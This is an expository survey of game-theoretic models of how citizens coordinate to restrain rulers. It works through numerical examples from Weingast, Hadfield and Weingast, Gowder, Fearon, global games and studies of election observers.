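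In this model, the groups move in turn and the group that proposes a revolt can predict the reply exactly, so doubt about what others will do is not what prevents resistance. Acemoglu and colleagues consider only equilibria in which behaviour depends on the current situation and not on who helped whom before, which rules out trigger strategies. Patience still works against the ruler, because democracy, once won, is permanent. But the model assumes this permanence, which is what Weingast set out to explain. If the leaders of the new democracy could also rob people, joining a revolt would be worth less and the ruler could prevent one with smaller bribes.

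In Acemoglu's account, inequality between the groups makes unrestrained kleptocracy less likely, because a highly productive group has more to gain from democracy and costs more to buy off. An economically powerful group can therefore help restrain a ruler. Although unequal treatment by the ruler weakens resistance, differences in what the groups have to lose do not always do so.

### Supporters who are also robbed

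Some rulers exploit even the people who keep them in power. In a country with two ethnic groups, *The Control of Politicians in Divided Societies* (Padró i Miquel, 2007) attributes this to the supporters' fear of the other group's rule. The ruler needs only his own group's support, and his supporters can remove him at any time without outside help. But the country has no settled way of choosing a successor, so the other group may take power in the confusion.

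Suppose a ruler from the other group would take 7 from the supporters in each period, a revolt has a one in five chance of bringing him in, and the supporters' discount factor is 0.9. If their own ruler takes 4.5 per period, a revolt saves them 4.5 now. But it also carries a one in five chance of losing an extra 2.5 in every later period, an expected discounted loss of 0.2 × 2.5 × 9 = 4.5. Their own ruler can therefore take up to 4.5 per period and stay in office. If a revolt carried no risk of letting the other group in, he couldn't take anything from them on balance.

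The group outside power does even worse. In Acemoglu's presentation of the model, the ruler can tax this group more than his own, limited only by its members' ability to change occupation. If herders can become farmers at a cost of 3, he can tax herding at 3 more than farming. Every extra unit he takes from his own farmers therefore lets him take an extra unit from the herders. To keep the farmers loyal while he taxes them, he spends too much on projects that benefit only them. The two groups' fears also reinforce each other, since the more a ruler from one group would take, the more a ruler from the other can take from his own supporters.

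In Weingast's model, the group that the ruler favors gets 9 and would be worse off under lawful rule, whereas Padró i Miquel's supporters may be much worse off than they would be under a lawful ruler. An ethnic group's loyalty to a leader is therefore weak evidence that it benefits from him, and cutting off his patronage might not end that loyalty. The two models also suggest different remedies. Weingast's groups have to agree to defend each other, but Padró i Miquel's supporters could act alone if they had a safe way to replace their leader. A dependable rule of succession might therefore help them more than a promise of support from the other group.

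All three accounts are theories. Lists of notorious dictators illustrate them but don't show which mechanism kept a given ruler in office. A ruler can also combine the mechanisms. He might pay one region, frighten a second with the prospect of rule by the first, and keep a third quiet because its people know he could bribe their neighbours.

### Why a pact may be needed

Weingast concludes that asymmetries among citizens are "difficult to resolve in a decentralized manner", that is, by people who each respond to events without any joint decision. When the ruler robs both groups, they at least want the same thing. Under divide and rule, a merchant who stays at home while the landowners lose their estates need not be confused or afraid, because his payoff of 9 gives him a reason to stay there.

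Honest disagreement about what counts as a transgression can also end cooperation, as it did for the flatmates with different cleaning schedules. The landowners might challenge a new land tax that the merchants think is overdue, and then see the merchants' acceptance of the tax as a betrayal. If there is a 10 per cent chance of such a dispute each year, the arrangement is more likely than not to collapse within seven years, even though both groups meant to keep it.

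The groups could be more forgiving. Suppose that after a group acquiesces, the ruler robs both groups for only one period before everyone returns to lawful rule and mutual defence. The merchants now compare a gain of 2 today with a loss of 6 next period, so they resist if their discount factor is at least 1/3 instead of 1/4. This requirement is only modestly stricter, and the arrangement can survive a mistake. But the groups would have to agree on how long the punishment lasts as well as what triggers it, and they are unlikely to reach the same answer independently.

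Groups can settle these points by agreement before there is a victim. A group that does not yet know its role could get 9 as the beneficiary or 2 as the victim, while lawful rule gives it 8 for certain. It prefers lawful rule unless it is more than 6/7, or about 86 per cent, sure of being the permanent beneficiary. Two groups of similar strength, or two that have each suffered under the same ruler, will usually both be less sure than that. A secure majority that expects every future ruler to come from its own ranks may be surer, and then the minority has little to offer it. This fits Weingast's interest in plural societies, where citizens divide along lines such as ethnicity or religion, and in elite pacts, in which the leaders of rival groups agree on limits that all of them will defend.

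The groups might also learn to help each other from experience, without such an agreement. If a ruler robs them in turn, each gets an average of 5.5 and has good reason to want 8. But they would have to learn this while he was offering one of them a bribe. Each would also need to see the other's help as the start of a policy, which a pact can state openly, rather than as a one-off favour.

Signing the pact does not change what the merchants get when the ruler next robs the landowners. They still get 9 by acquiescing or 7 by keeping their word, and no court will enforce the pact. It can only work by changing what they expect to happen afterwards, so its terms must be clear enough for both groups to recognise a breach, and public enough for each to know that the other has recognised it. In Weingast's account, constitutions serve this purpose.

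## How public rules tell citizens when to resist

A pact between landowners and merchants works only if both recognise a breach when it happens. Suppose the ruler is considering ten ways of raising money from them, including a forced loan, a wool tax and a harbour toll. Each group regards six of the ten as robbery, but nobody outside the group knows which six. If the two lists are unrelated, there is a 36 per cent chance that both groups object to any particular measure. In the basic game, the ruler holds back only if he thinks a joint challenge is at least 50 per cent likely, so he gains by trying any of the ten, even though each group would fight over most of them. The two lists must share at least two measures, but the groups cannot deter him from trying those either, because nobody knows which they are.

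### Constitutions and pacts as focal points

A constitution can solve this coordination problem by making certain acts stand out. If it bans forced loans, and each group knows that the other has read it, each can treat a forced loan as the signal to resist. Like the crown in Myerson's parlour game, the ban changes only what each group expects the other to do. For this reason, Ordeshook treats constitutions as devices for selecting an equilibrium.

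The text doesn't have to match anyone's own list. Suppose it bans four of the ten measures, and the landowners regard three of those four as robbery. They must still put up with three other measures they hate, and they must help resist one they don't mind. But they are now safe from three measures that they had no protection from before.

A pact between elites works in the same way. Gowder (2016), in *The logic of commitment*, sees such a pact in Magna Carta, the charter that rebel nobles won from the English king in 1215. Under it, the king could use force against the nobles only according to law. In return, the nobles laid the groundwork for institutions through which the Crown could regulate them.

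Even with a written text, someone has to decide the cases it does not clearly cover, and a group that has lost nothing needs a reason to join in resisting.

### Hadfield and Weingast's model

Weingast took up both problems with Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics. Their 2012 model has two buyers and a seller, but they note that these could equally be citizens and a sovereign. No court or police force can punish the seller. The buyers can punish him only by refusing to buy from him, and they cannot meet to agree on a boycott.

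Suppose a baker and a brewer buy grain from the same dealer every month. Each pays 10 in advance for grain worth 20 to them, and supplying it properly costs the dealer 6. Each month, there is a one in four chance for each buyer that the dealer can save this 6 by delivering something the buyer would find worthless and consider a breach. Both would keep buying even if he cheated at every opportunity, because each would still make an average profit of 5 a month.

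Each buyer judges deliveries by a private standard that nobody else can work out. The baker keeps almost no stock, so grain that comes two days late is useless to her. The brewer might not notice the delay, but he rejects grain in damp sacks.

The dealer loses 4 when a buyer stays away for a month. With a discount factor of 0.9, he counts that loss as 3.6 when he decides whether to cheat. Cheating saves him 6, so one boycott is too weak to deter him, but two together cost him 7.2. He will therefore treat the baker properly only if he expects the brewer to give up a month's profit as well, even though the delivery did the brewer no harm.

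Hadfield and Weingast then add an institution that classifies deliveries as wrongful or not. It might be a guild, a court or a council of village elders, and it has no power to enforce anything. When a buyer complains, the institution announces its verdict to everyone. If the verdict is "wrongful", both buyers are supposed to boycott the dealer for a month.

Whether a buyer joins in depends on how well the institution's rules match her own standard. Let *r* be the share of the wrongs she cares about that the institution also classifies as wrongs. Undeterred cheating costs her 5 a month on average, so deterrence under these rules saves her 5*r* a month. A boycott costs her this month's profit of 5. With a discount factor of 0.9, savings of 5*r* in every later month are worth 45*r* now, so she joins if 45*r* ≥ 5, or *r* ≥ 1/9. In general, if *V* is the value of the goods, *P* the price, θ the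 chance of a wrong and δ the discount factor, the condition is

*r* ≥ [(1 − δ)/δ] × [(1 − θ)*V* − *P*]/(θ*V*).

Patient buyers will therefore support rules very different from their own. If the baker is only half sure that the brewer will join, she will join only if the rules cover at least 2/9 of the wrongs she cares about, instead of 1/9. If her discount factor were below 1/2, she would not join under any rules.

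This condition assumes that a boycott, which cannot undo the bad delivery, secures good behaviour later. In the model, it does so by showing that the rules still suit the buyer. She has to show this because her view of the rules may change and nobody else can see how well they fit her private standard. If she goes on buying after a wrongful delivery, the brewer and the dealer conclude that she has given up on the rules. The brewer then has no reason to boycott on her behalf, and the dealer cheats whenever he can. The privacy of the buyers' standards therefore gives them a reason to punish, even though it also makes it hard for them to agree.

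As in Weingast's trigger strategy, one failure to help ends the cooperation. But here the buyers stop helping because they no longer expect a boycott to work, not because they want to retaliate.

An earlier version, *What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2011), describes how such an arrangement might begin. One buyer boycotts alone for a month, names the rules she is acting under and waits to see whether the other joins. With the numbers above, the baker would start a boycott only if the rules covered at least 23 per cent of the wrongs she cares about, or 47 per cent if she thought the brewer had only a 50 per cent chance of joining. The brewer needs only 11 per cent, because he joins once she has shown she is serious. She can choose rules that favour her somewhat, but if they do too little for him, he won't join and she will have given up her profits for nothing.

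### What the rules have to be like

A buyer deciding whether to join a boycott has to predict how the institution will classify future deliveries and whether the other buyers will predict the same. Hadfield and Weingast derive the features of law from what she needs to make these predictions.

The rules must be public, because both buyers and the dealer have to know what counts as a wrong. They must also be clear. Suppose each buyer interprets an unclear rule correctly nine times in ten, independently of the other. In 19 per cent of breaches, at least one buyer will stay in the market by mistake and seem to have abandoned the rules. After four breaches, the arrangement is more likely than not to have collapsed. Even a clearly written rule will sometimes be ambiguous, so everyone has to recognise the same person or body as the final authority on what it means. In medieval Iceland, an official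 called the Law Speaker had this role.

Stability matters because the buyer gives something up by boycotting today and benefits only later. If there is a 20 per cent chance each month that the rules will lapse for good, the rules have to cover 39 per cent of the wrongs she cares about, instead of 11 per cent, for the boycott to be worthwhile to her. The institution also has to apply its rules as announced, and only to acts that come afterwards. Otherwise the dealer cannot avoid a boycott by behaving well.

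No institution can list every wrong in advance, especially when it doesn't know the buyers' circumstances. The rules therefore have to be general enough for the baker to work out how they apply to a problem only she can foresee. The person who applies them must also be neutral, because if the judge were the dealer's cousin, the baker would have to predict the judge's family loyalties as well as his reading of the rules.

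The baker also needs a chance to argue her case. A judge who has only met bakers with full storerooms may think a two-day delay is harmless. If she can explain how she works, he may rule that the late delivery wronged her, and his reasons will help others predict the next ruling. Otherwise, the rules will protect her less as her business changes, and eventually she may not think they are worth joining a boycott to defend.

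Finally, the rules must protect everyone whose help is needed to enforce them. If they covered only wrongs against the baker, the brewer would never join a boycott, and the baker would lose her protection too.

Legal philosophers such as Lon Fuller had already listed similar features that make rules law. Hadfield and Weingast's list does not depend on people believing in fairness, since the buyers in their model care only about profit. They also see it as an improvement on earlier coordination models, including Weingast's own, which are equally compatible with a consistent dictatorship.

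The proof does not establish everything on the list. It shows that perfectly clear rules are sufficient, but not how much ambiguity the arrangement could survive. With only two buyers, each could also ask a trusted oracle about every delivery, so the argument for open reasoning assumes there are too many people and disputes for that. The International Center for Law & Economics, in its summary *What is Law?*, calls the model an existence proof, meaning that it shows such an order is possible without predicting where one will arise.

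The model also leaves out free-riding, because a boycott fails unless both buyers take part. In a large market, a buyer who ignored a boycott would still suffer some harm if others saw her and lost confidence in the rules, but that risk is a real deterrent only in groups small enough for people to notice.

### Who can announce a breach

Gowder explains the power of the United States Supreme Court in a similar way. The court cannot force politicians to obey it. But when it rules that they have broken the law, each citizen learns that others will probably see the matter the same way, and politicians comply because voters could then act together to punish them.

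If a court works by sending a signal, a jury of ordinary citizens might do the same job, or a court whose declarations bind nobody. Gowder imagines a newspaper editor so widely trusted that the public punishes any government that ignores his condemnation. Courts have advantages over editors, such as legal protection from retaliation and a public role that makes them an obvious place to look.

But setting up a court does not make citizens willing to act on its rulings. Even if a constitution declares judges independent and officials leave them alone, officials can ignore rulings that citizens will not defend. Gowder therefore expects independent courts to come after a widespread commitment to the law rather than to produce one.

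### Why equal law may last longer

The rules Hadfield and Weingast describe have to protect only the people whose help is needed to punish a wrongdoer. If a boycott by two members of the elite is enough to punish a dishonest seller, the rules don't have to protect a peasant he also cheats. Gowder argues that such narrow protection is fragile, because the set of people whose help is needed can change.

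Suppose the king holds 35 per cent of the power in a country, the nobles 40 per cent and the merchants 25 per cent, and the stronger side wins a conflict. The nobles alone can defend a law that protects only them. Then the king builds a standing army and takes 10 points of power from the nobles. He now has 45 per cent and they have 30, so they need the merchants' help to defeat him. If the law already protects the merchants, they have a reason to fight for it. If it doesn't, the nobles must quickly offer them its protection or face a dictatorship.

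Over a long enough period, law that serves more people should therefore survive more of these shocks. Gowder cautions, however, that the law may favour a narrow elite for centuries if nobody tests it. An elite that gains a great deal from unequal law may also defend it through small setbacks that would lead lukewarm citizens to abandon equal law. And although equal law helps people defend power they already have, it doesn't give power to people who have none.

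Visible equality also helps citizens trust each other. If a law openly takes everyone's interests into account, each citizen has reason to think the others will defend it. People whom the law treats as inferior may stop supporting it, even if they would be worse off without it. Gowder sees this in Malcolm X's rejection of the American legal system, which Gowder thinks narrow self-interest cannot explain.

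Gowder tested the argument with a computer simulation of 1,000 citizens, divided into two to five groups, and an elite of 100. At the start of each run, the program distributes 10,000 units of power and 10,000 units of "legal goods", which represent the benefits of law. In each round, the elite can leave the legal goods alone, try to seize them all, or bribe some groups and seize the rest. Each citizen then decides whether to resist, based on what they stand to lose, how many others they expect to resist and how committed they are to the law. The chance of defeating the elite equals the resisters' share of all power. Between rounds, power shifts at random from one group to another. A run ends when the elite win or after 1,000 rounds.

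Gowder ran the simulation 201,000 times, and in 88.5 per cent of runs the law survived all 1,000 rounds. Unequal power between groups of citizens predicted failure most reliably, probably because the elite could cheaply bribe one powerful group. Unequal legal goods between groups also predicted failure, as his argument implies.

Other results fit the theory less well. Equality among the citizens made the law last longer in the simulation, but runs tended to end slightly sooner when citizens as a whole began with more of the legal goods and the elite with less, perhaps because this left the elite more to steal. The initial level of trust had a weak and inconsistent effect, which Gowder cannot fully explain. If resistance depends on what citizens expect of each other, trust should have a clearer effect, but it also changes during a run, so its starting level may matter little.

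The simulation is modest evidence. Its players consider only the current round, and Gowder warns that the size of each effect may depend on how he wrote the equations. He also assumed that citizens who get more than the average are more committed to the law, so part of the link between treatment and loyalty comes from that assumption.

### A law that covers more of what rulers do

Rules can also differ in how much of government they cover. In *Missing Discussions*, Gitmez, Robinson and Shadmehr use this difference to explain why Muslim thinkers from the seventh century to the eighteenth apparently developed no tradition of arguing for institutions that would constrain a ruler, such as a council with power to block his decisions. The absence is puzzling because these thinkers worried about tyranny and knew much of the relevant Greek philosophy.

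In the model, a ruler chooses one of two policies. A good ruler picks the one that is right for the majority, while a bad ruler, who favours a minority, wants the wrong one half the time. If religious law covers the issue, which happens with probability *p*, everyone knows which policy is right and the majority can revolt against the wrong one. If it doesn't, people cannot tell whether the ruler has chosen the wrong policy, so they do not revolt and a bad ruler can choose the policy he wants.

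The alternative is to divide power between two rulers, so that a wrong policy goes through only if both are bad. If each is bad with probability *q*, this reduces the chance of bad government from *q* to *q*². It also has a cost, μ, in delay and administration. When the threat of revolt is strong enough to deter a bad ruler on every issue that the law covers, the second ruler is worth

(1 − *p*)(*q* − *q*²) − μ

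to the majority. Suppose half of all rulers are bad and μ is 0.1. If the law covers a fifth of all issues, dividing power brings a benefit of 0.2, twice its cost. If the law covers four-fifths of them, the benefit is only 0.05, and the majority does better to rely on revolt.

Islamic law covered taxation, contracts, inheritance and war, whereas religious law had a much narrower scope in Christian Europe and almost none in Greece and Rome. The three argue that Muslim scholars therefore had less reason to think about institutions to constrain rulers. Jewish law was also broad, and the Jewish tradition of the first and second temple periods also lacked discussion of such institutions. Broad law is more effective against abuses when the population is united, because people can use their knowledge of an abuse only if they can act together.

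The model predicts more revolts where people rely on revolts instead of institutions. *Missing Discussions* reports the political historian Samuel Finer's finding that between the seventh and tenth centuries the Caliphate had a violent incident every 7.4 years on average, compared with every 16.7 years in Byzantium. These figures fit the prediction, but they also show that making abuses easy to identify does not reliably prevent them.

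There are other explanations for the difference between the two regions. Blaydes and Chaney, for instance, argue that Muslim rulers used slave soldiers and so had less need to bargain with local elites for military support. That would explain why institutions to constrain rulers did not develop, but not why scholars did not recommend them. With so few traditions to compare, it is hard to tell whether the scope of the law caused the difference.

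### Staying just inside the line

Even a broad law has gaps. For example, it may set a tax of 10 per cent on certain goods without saying how the ruler should spend the money. A bad ruler in the model fully exploits such gaps, and a clear rule also lets him see exactly how much he can take.

Suppose the landowners and merchants agree to resist any seizure of more than 3 from each group. With the payoffs of the basic game, the ruler can take 2.9 from each without resistance from either group, which brings him 8.9 instead of 6.

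A vague standard, such as a ban on "oppressive" taxes, leaves the ruler less sure of what he can get away with, but it also leaves each group less sure whether the other will object. Suppose each group's private idea of where oppression begins is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 6. If the ruler takes 2.4 from each, a group that objects sees a 40 per cent chance that the other objects too. It can expect to recover 0.96 by challenging him, at a cost of 1, so it gives in. If he takes 3, any group that objects will challenge him, and there is a one in four chance that both will. His expected payoff is then 6.75, compared with 8.4 if he takes 2.4.

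A clear line at 1.5 works better than the vague standard, which works better than a clear line at 3. The groups could defend a line as low as 1, the amount they lose by challenging the ruler. Clear rules therefore work best when citizens can agree to draw the line close to lawful conduct. If they can only agree to forbid the worst abuses, the ruler can safely commit all the lesser ones.

A court can make evasion harder by extending a rule to acts that nobody foresaw, such as by treating a compulsory "gift" as a forced loan. Hadfield and Weingast's open process allows for this. But each extension is less predictable than the original rule, and a ruler who expects the court to extend rules this way has more reason to try to control the court.

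A ruler can also leave the courts alone and act outside them. *Blogging the ARPS*, a 2014 Bleeding Heart Libertarians post about the model, objects that it explains legal order but not the rule of law. England's ordinary courts could function normally while the Star Chamber, a court run by the king's councillors, operated beside them. On this view, the rule of law also requires the state to exercise no power outside the law and, above all, to imprison nobody without trial. The post adds that the model gives too little weight to corruption among judges, police and officials.

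The post expects Hadfield and Weingast to answer that a corrupt judge already fails their test of neutrality. They could also answer that the institution can classify imprisonment without trial as a wrong like any other. That is a good reply for abuses people can see, but a ruler can keep a prison secret, and citizens cannot coordinate against one they do not know about. The model leaves out this problem because in it everyone observes everything the seller does.

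### Unjust rules and captured judges

A focal point can sustain an unjust order as well as a just one. Gowder argues that the United States before the abolition of slavery had a rule of law for white people only. Those whose support the system needed could rely on the law and on each other, but the law did not protect enslaved people. A group may even help enforce laws that harm it, because it would be worse off if the whole system failed.

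In these models, a ruler has reason to make fair rules because he needs people's help to enforce them. A ruler with enough police of his own does not need that help, so he has less reason to make his rules general or to listen to arguments. Hadfield and Weingast therefore doubt that the rule of law can survive if a state agency does all the enforcing.

The ruler may also try to control the institution that classifies his acts. In an extension of the model in *Missing Discussions*, rulers pay jurists to overlook abuses or reinterpret the law, which has the same effect as narrowing the law's scope. The caliph al-Ma'mun tried coercion in 833, when he began an inquisition that pressed judges and scholars to accept that God had created the Quran. The historian Montgomery Watt saw a political purpose in this doctrine. If God had created the book, he could have created a different one in other circumstances,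 and a caliph who acted with divine authority might set some of its commands aside.

Jurists who depart too far from what people know of the law lose their following, which limits what a ruler can buy from them. But the limit can be loose. In the grain market, the buyers keep supporting the institution as long as it recognises one in nine of the wrongs they care about, because without it they would have no protection. A dealer who controlled it could have it excuse the other eight. The buyers would be better off with an honest judge, but to switch, they would all have to start listening to the same one.

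## Elections and doubt about what others will do

Even an honest judge can coordinate citizens only against acts they know about. Much of what a ruler does affects people one at a time. If he doubles one merchant's licence fee, her neighbours may never hear of it, and she may not know whether he is robbing her or the government's costs have gone up. In the models discussed so far, everyone sees what the ruler has done. Fearon drops this assumption to explain why citizens who can make a ruler hold elections by threatening to revolt don't use the same threat to make him govern well.

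Przeworski's comparison of elections to a coin toss does not explain why the two sides would hold elections. If elections only gave each side a turn in office, tossing a real coin would be cheaper, and the two sides could weight it to match their relative military strength. If they disliked risk, they would do better still by leaving one side in office and dividing the proceeds.

### What elections add to the threat of revolt

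In each period, Fearon's ruler divides a fixed sum between himself and the citizens. The citizens can then protest at a cost, and he loses office if enough of them do. Suppose the sum is 100, there are nine citizens, and everyone's discount factor is 0.9. If the citizens can all see how he divides the money, they can make him hand over 90, or 10 each. Keeping 10 in every period is worth 100 to him now, as much as taking everything once and losing office. As in Weingast's trigger strategy, they all protest if he shortchanges anyone, because they expect him to take everything from then on if they don't. Elections would add nothing here, since no arrangement could get the citizens more than 90.

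Suppose each citizen sees only her own share. If the ruler gives one of them nothing, only she knows, and he can ignore her if she protests alone. He can then do the same to the rest. A lone protester might warn the others, but in a large country the police may remove her before anyone notices. Fearon shows that if small protests go unseen, the citizens get nothing in any equilibrium without protests.

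Elections solve this problem. Each citizen votes for the ruler if she got her 10 and against him if she didn't, and all citizens revolt if he cancels the vote or stays after losing. They no longer need to know how he treated everyone else, only whether the election took place and who won, so they can again make him hand over 90. A known date helps because a ruler who could choose the date could keep postponing the election without clearly breaking the rule.

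The voting rule affects who gets the money. If the ruler needs every vote, he pays each of the nine citizens 10. If he needs a majority, he can pay five of them 18 each and the other four nothing. If the ruler picks the five at random each time, each citizen still gets 10 on average. If he always picks the same five, majority rule becomes a form of divide and rule.

Citizens may also be unable to tell whether the ruler stole from them or they had bad luck, such as a poor harvest. Fearon studies this problem with a single citizen who can remove the ruler by herself. Suppose a revolt costs her 20, and in one period out of five bad luck wipes out whatever the ruler gave her. If she tolerated bad periods, he could steal and blame bad luck, so she has to revolt after every one, even if he was honest. Because he will often lose office through no fault of his own, he needs a larger share to keep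 him honest, so he hands over at most 72. After bad luck and the cost of her revolts, she gets 53.6 on average.

With elections, the citizen can vote the ruler out after a bad period instead of revolting, and he leaves because she would revolt if he stayed. Avoiding the losses from a revolt raises her average payoff to 57.6. She still removes some honest rulers because she cannot see what they did. If she could, the ruler would hand over 90 and her average payoff would be 72.

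### Losers with an army and rulers who cheat a little

In the 2011 version of his paper, Fearon considers two threats to this arrangement. One is a ruling faction that controls the army and may prefer to fight after losing an election. Suppose holding office is worth 10 per period and holding it permanently is worth 100. If the faction fights, it loses 20 but has an even chance of keeping power for good, so fighting is worth 30 on average. If it expects never to return to office, it fights. The winners could promise to pay it to leave, but they would have little reason to keep paying once it had given up the army.

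A party system in which today's losers can win later may solve this problem. If the faction expects to hold office in 40 per cent of later periods, leaving office is worth 36, so it leaves. But elections then control rulers less well, because a party that expects to return loses less when voters punish it for stealing.

The other threat is subtle fraud. Everyone notices if a ruler cancels an election, but if he bans one candidate, buys a television station and pads the count in a few districts, some citizens will think he stole the election and others will think he won narrowly. They again have different private evidence and cannot tell who would join a revolt. Fearon observes that elected rulers often become dictators through steps too small to give a clear signal for revolt, and in 2006 he cited Putin's Russia as an example.

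In Fearon's 2011 model, a ruler may still prefer fair elections if organisations in society can observe and announce how discontented people are. The alternative is an autocracy in which the ruler provides public goods but sometimes faces damaging revolts.

### Revolt when nobody is sure of the regime's strength

Economists use global games to study the effect of small differences in private evidence. These are coordination games in which each player has a slightly different estimate of the situation. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced them in 1993, and Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin used them in 1998 to study currency attacks, which succeed if enough speculators sell the currency. A revolt that succeeds if enough citizens join has the same structure.

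In the simplest case, a regime's strength is the share of citizens needed to bring it down. A citizen who joins a revolt gets 1 − *c* if it succeeds and −*c* if it fails, and a citizen who stays home gets 0. When *c* is 0.3 and everyone knows the regime's strength, any strength between 0 and 1 gives two equilibria, one in which everyone joins and one in which nobody does.

Now suppose each citizen has only a private estimate of the regime's strength, which may be wrong by up to 0.05 in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely. A regime with strength below 0 falls even if nobody revolts. A citizen whose estimate is 0.02 or less sees at least a 30 per cent chance that the regime is this weak, which is enough to cover her cost, so she joins whatever she expects the others to do.

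Other citizens can work this out. If the regime's strength is below about 0.06, enough people will have estimates of 0.02 or less to bring it down. Citizens with estimates up to about 0.08 therefore join too, which is enough to bring down regimes with strengths up to about 0.12, and so on. Similar reasoning works downwards from 1. A regime stronger than 1 survives even if everyone revolts, so citizens with estimates above 1.02 stay at home. Regimes slightly weaker than 1 then survive as well, which keeps more citizens at home. The two chains of reasoning meet at 0.7, so regimes weaker than that fall and stronger ones survive.

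The general formula for this critical strength is 1 − *c*. A citizen who is exactly undecided about joining doesn't know whether her estimate is high or low compared with other people's, so she thinks any share of the population, from none to all, is equally likely to have lower estimates and revolt. At a critical strength of *S*, she therefore gives the revolt a 1 − *S* chance of success. She is undecided only if this chance equals her cost, so *S* = 1 − *c*.

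In the example, the undecided citizen's estimate is 0.72. If the regime's strength is 0.69, 80 per cent of citizens have lower estimates and revolt, so the regime falls. If its strength is 0.71, only 60 per cent revolt and it survives.

The regime's strength and the cost of joining a revolt now determine what citizens expect of each other, so two identical countries have the same outcome. In Weingast's game, they could have opposite regimes if their citizens had different expectations of each other. A ruler who raises the cost of joining from 0.3 to 0.5 saves any regime with a strength between 0.5 and 0.7. A regime with a strength of 0.8 survives even though its citizens could bring it down together.

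Carlsson and van Damme's result for two players is similar. If each player has slight private doubts about the payoffs, and each action would be clearly right in some extreme case, then each player does what would be best if the other were equally likely to choose either action. In the basic game, a group challenges a theft of 6 if it thinks the other group is at least 1/6 likely to challenge. This threshold is below 1/2, so both groups would challenge. If the ruler took less than 2 from each group, the threshold would be above 1/2 and both would acquiesce.

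### When everyone sees the same news

Strong public information can bring several equilibria back. Suppose citizens also see an opinion poll that gives a public estimate of the regime's strength. Let the errors in the poll and in the private estimates follow bell curves, with a standard deviation, or typical error, of 0.05 for the private estimates. If *c* is still 0.3, the results depend on how accurate the poll is:

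| Typical error of the poll | Strength shown by the poll | Regimes that fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | Those weaker than 0.78 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | Those weaker than 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | Those weaker than 0.01 or those weaker than 0.99, depending on what citizens expect of each other |

With the more accurate poll, almost any regime can survive or fall, depending on whether citizens expect each other to stay at home or revolt. Everyone knows that everyone else has seen the poll, so citizens rely less on their private estimates when predicting what others will do. If errors follow a bell curve, there is always a single equilibrium when the typical private error is at most about 2.5 times the square of the typical public error. This limit on the private error is 0.1 for the less accurate poll and 0.025 for the more accurate one.

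*Elections, Protest, and Alternation of Power* (Little, Tucker and LaGatta 2013) treats an election result as this kind of public information. In the model, the result only helps citizens judge how unpopular the ruler is, and therefore how many others are likely to protest. Nothing forces him to leave if he gets less than half the vote. Each citizen also has a private opinion of the ruler, enjoys protesting if she dislikes him, and is safer protesting in a larger crowd. The ruler sees the result and leaves if he expects a large enough protest.

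If elections are informative and citizens are not too polarised, some results can lead to either a large protest or a small one. The rule that a candidate needs 50 per cent can then act as a focal point. Citizens protest if a ruler with 49 per cent stays in office but accept him if he gets 51, so a ruler who loses leaves without a fight. When citizens are highly polarised, their decisions depend more on their own feelings and less on what they expect others to do. There may then be only one equilibrium, in which case the 50 per cent rule does not affect whether they protest.

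A ruler may still leave after a bad result in that case, but the vote share below which he leaves need not be 50 per cent. Suppose everyone expected him to get 80 per cent and he announces 55. Citizens learn that he is less popular than they thought, and protests may remove him even though he officially won. Little and colleagues use this to explain why some rulers leave quietly after losing, as George H. W. Bush did, while others leave only after protests. Eduard Shevardnadze left in Georgia in 2003 after protests against a fraudulent election that his party had officially won. A ruler who is unsure how large the protests will be may wait to see them before deciding whether to leave.

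### Censorship and shows of support

In this model, fraud helps a ruler less if everyone knows how large it is. If citizens know that he has added 10 points to his vote, they read 55 per cent as 45. He gains more if they underestimate the fraud, or if they disagree about it and cannot tell how others read the result.

A parade or a packed rally can work like the poll. In the first two rows of the table, raising the public estimate from 0.6 to 0.8 saves regimes with strengths between 0.63 and 0.78. Such a display works only if people believe what they see, and they will discount a crowd they know the ruler paid to attend.

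Censorship can also stop a small protest from growing. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) describes the economist Timur Kuran's account of how protests grow, in which people hide their dislike of a regime but differ in how much opposition they need to see before they show it. Suppose one of ten dissidents will protest alone, another will join once she sees one protester, a third once he sees two, and so on. All ten end up protesting. If the ruler hides the first protest from the others, nine stay at home, even though nobody's opinion of him has changed.

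News of revolts abroad may also affect whether people expect resistance at home. Fearon notes that the share of countries that were democracies rose from about a third to almost a half between 1989 and 1992. Of the 31 transitions in those years, 18 were outside Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. He thinks it unlikely that so many countries reached some critical level of income or equality at once, and more likely that people who saw a dictator fall elsewhere found it easier to expect resistance at home. He does not claim that his models explain this spread, but if he is right about its cause, a dictator would have a reason to censor news of foreign revolts as well as local ones.

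Suppressing information also has disadvantages for the ruler. Gehlbach and colleagues describe models in which harsh repression makes protest less likely but more effective, because people who protest despite the danger must oppose the regime strongly. Rulers may also benefit from small local protests, which give them information that they would otherwise get from a free press or competitive elections.

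Making public information vague does not always help a ruler. In the last row of the table, accurate information protects nearly every regime if citizens expect each other to stay at home. A convincing election victory could therefore help a ruler whose opponents are already discouraged, while a surprisingly poor result could help the opposition organise. The models allow for both effects, and Knutsen, Nygård and Wig report in *Autocratic Elections* that many prominent studies find that elections stabilise dictatorships, while others find that they destabilise them.

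### Election observers

If a ruler's opponents will accuse him of fraud whether or not he cheats, citizens learn very little from their accusations, and he gains little by holding a clean election. Hyde and Marinov (2014), in *Information and Self-Enforcing Democracy*, argue that reputable foreign observers can change this. Suppose half of all elections are stolen, and observers judge correctly nine times in ten. After a negative report, citizens can be 90 per cent sure that the ruler cheated, and each knows that the others have heard the same report. After a positive report, they can be 90 per cent sure that he didn't, so a loser who falsely alleges fraud will have trouble mobilising protesters.

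Hyde and Marinov find that protests after elections are more likely and last longer when international observers issue negative reports. This fits their argument, but observers are also more likely to criticise the worst elections, which might have provoked protests anyway. The pattern alone cannot show how much the reports add to the anger people already felt.

An earlier study by Hyde, which Fearon cites, comes closer to an experiment. In Armenia's 2003 presidential election, observers visited an effectively random selection of polling stations. In the first round, the incumbent received almost 6 per cent less on average at those stations than elsewhere, and the difference was larger in cities. This is good evidence that observers reduce fraud where they are present, but not direct evidence that their reports help citizens coordinate. On that point Fearon cites Ukraine, where reports by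 domestic and foreign monitors prompted the mass protests of 2004–05 that removed the incumbents.

Observers can also disagree. Fearon cites Thomas Carothers, a scholar of election monitoring, who warns that a growing number of monitoring groups often produces confused signals and that calling an election "free and fair" is partly a matter of judgement. If a ruler can find one friendly delegation to praise his election, he may restore much of the doubt that the others have removed.

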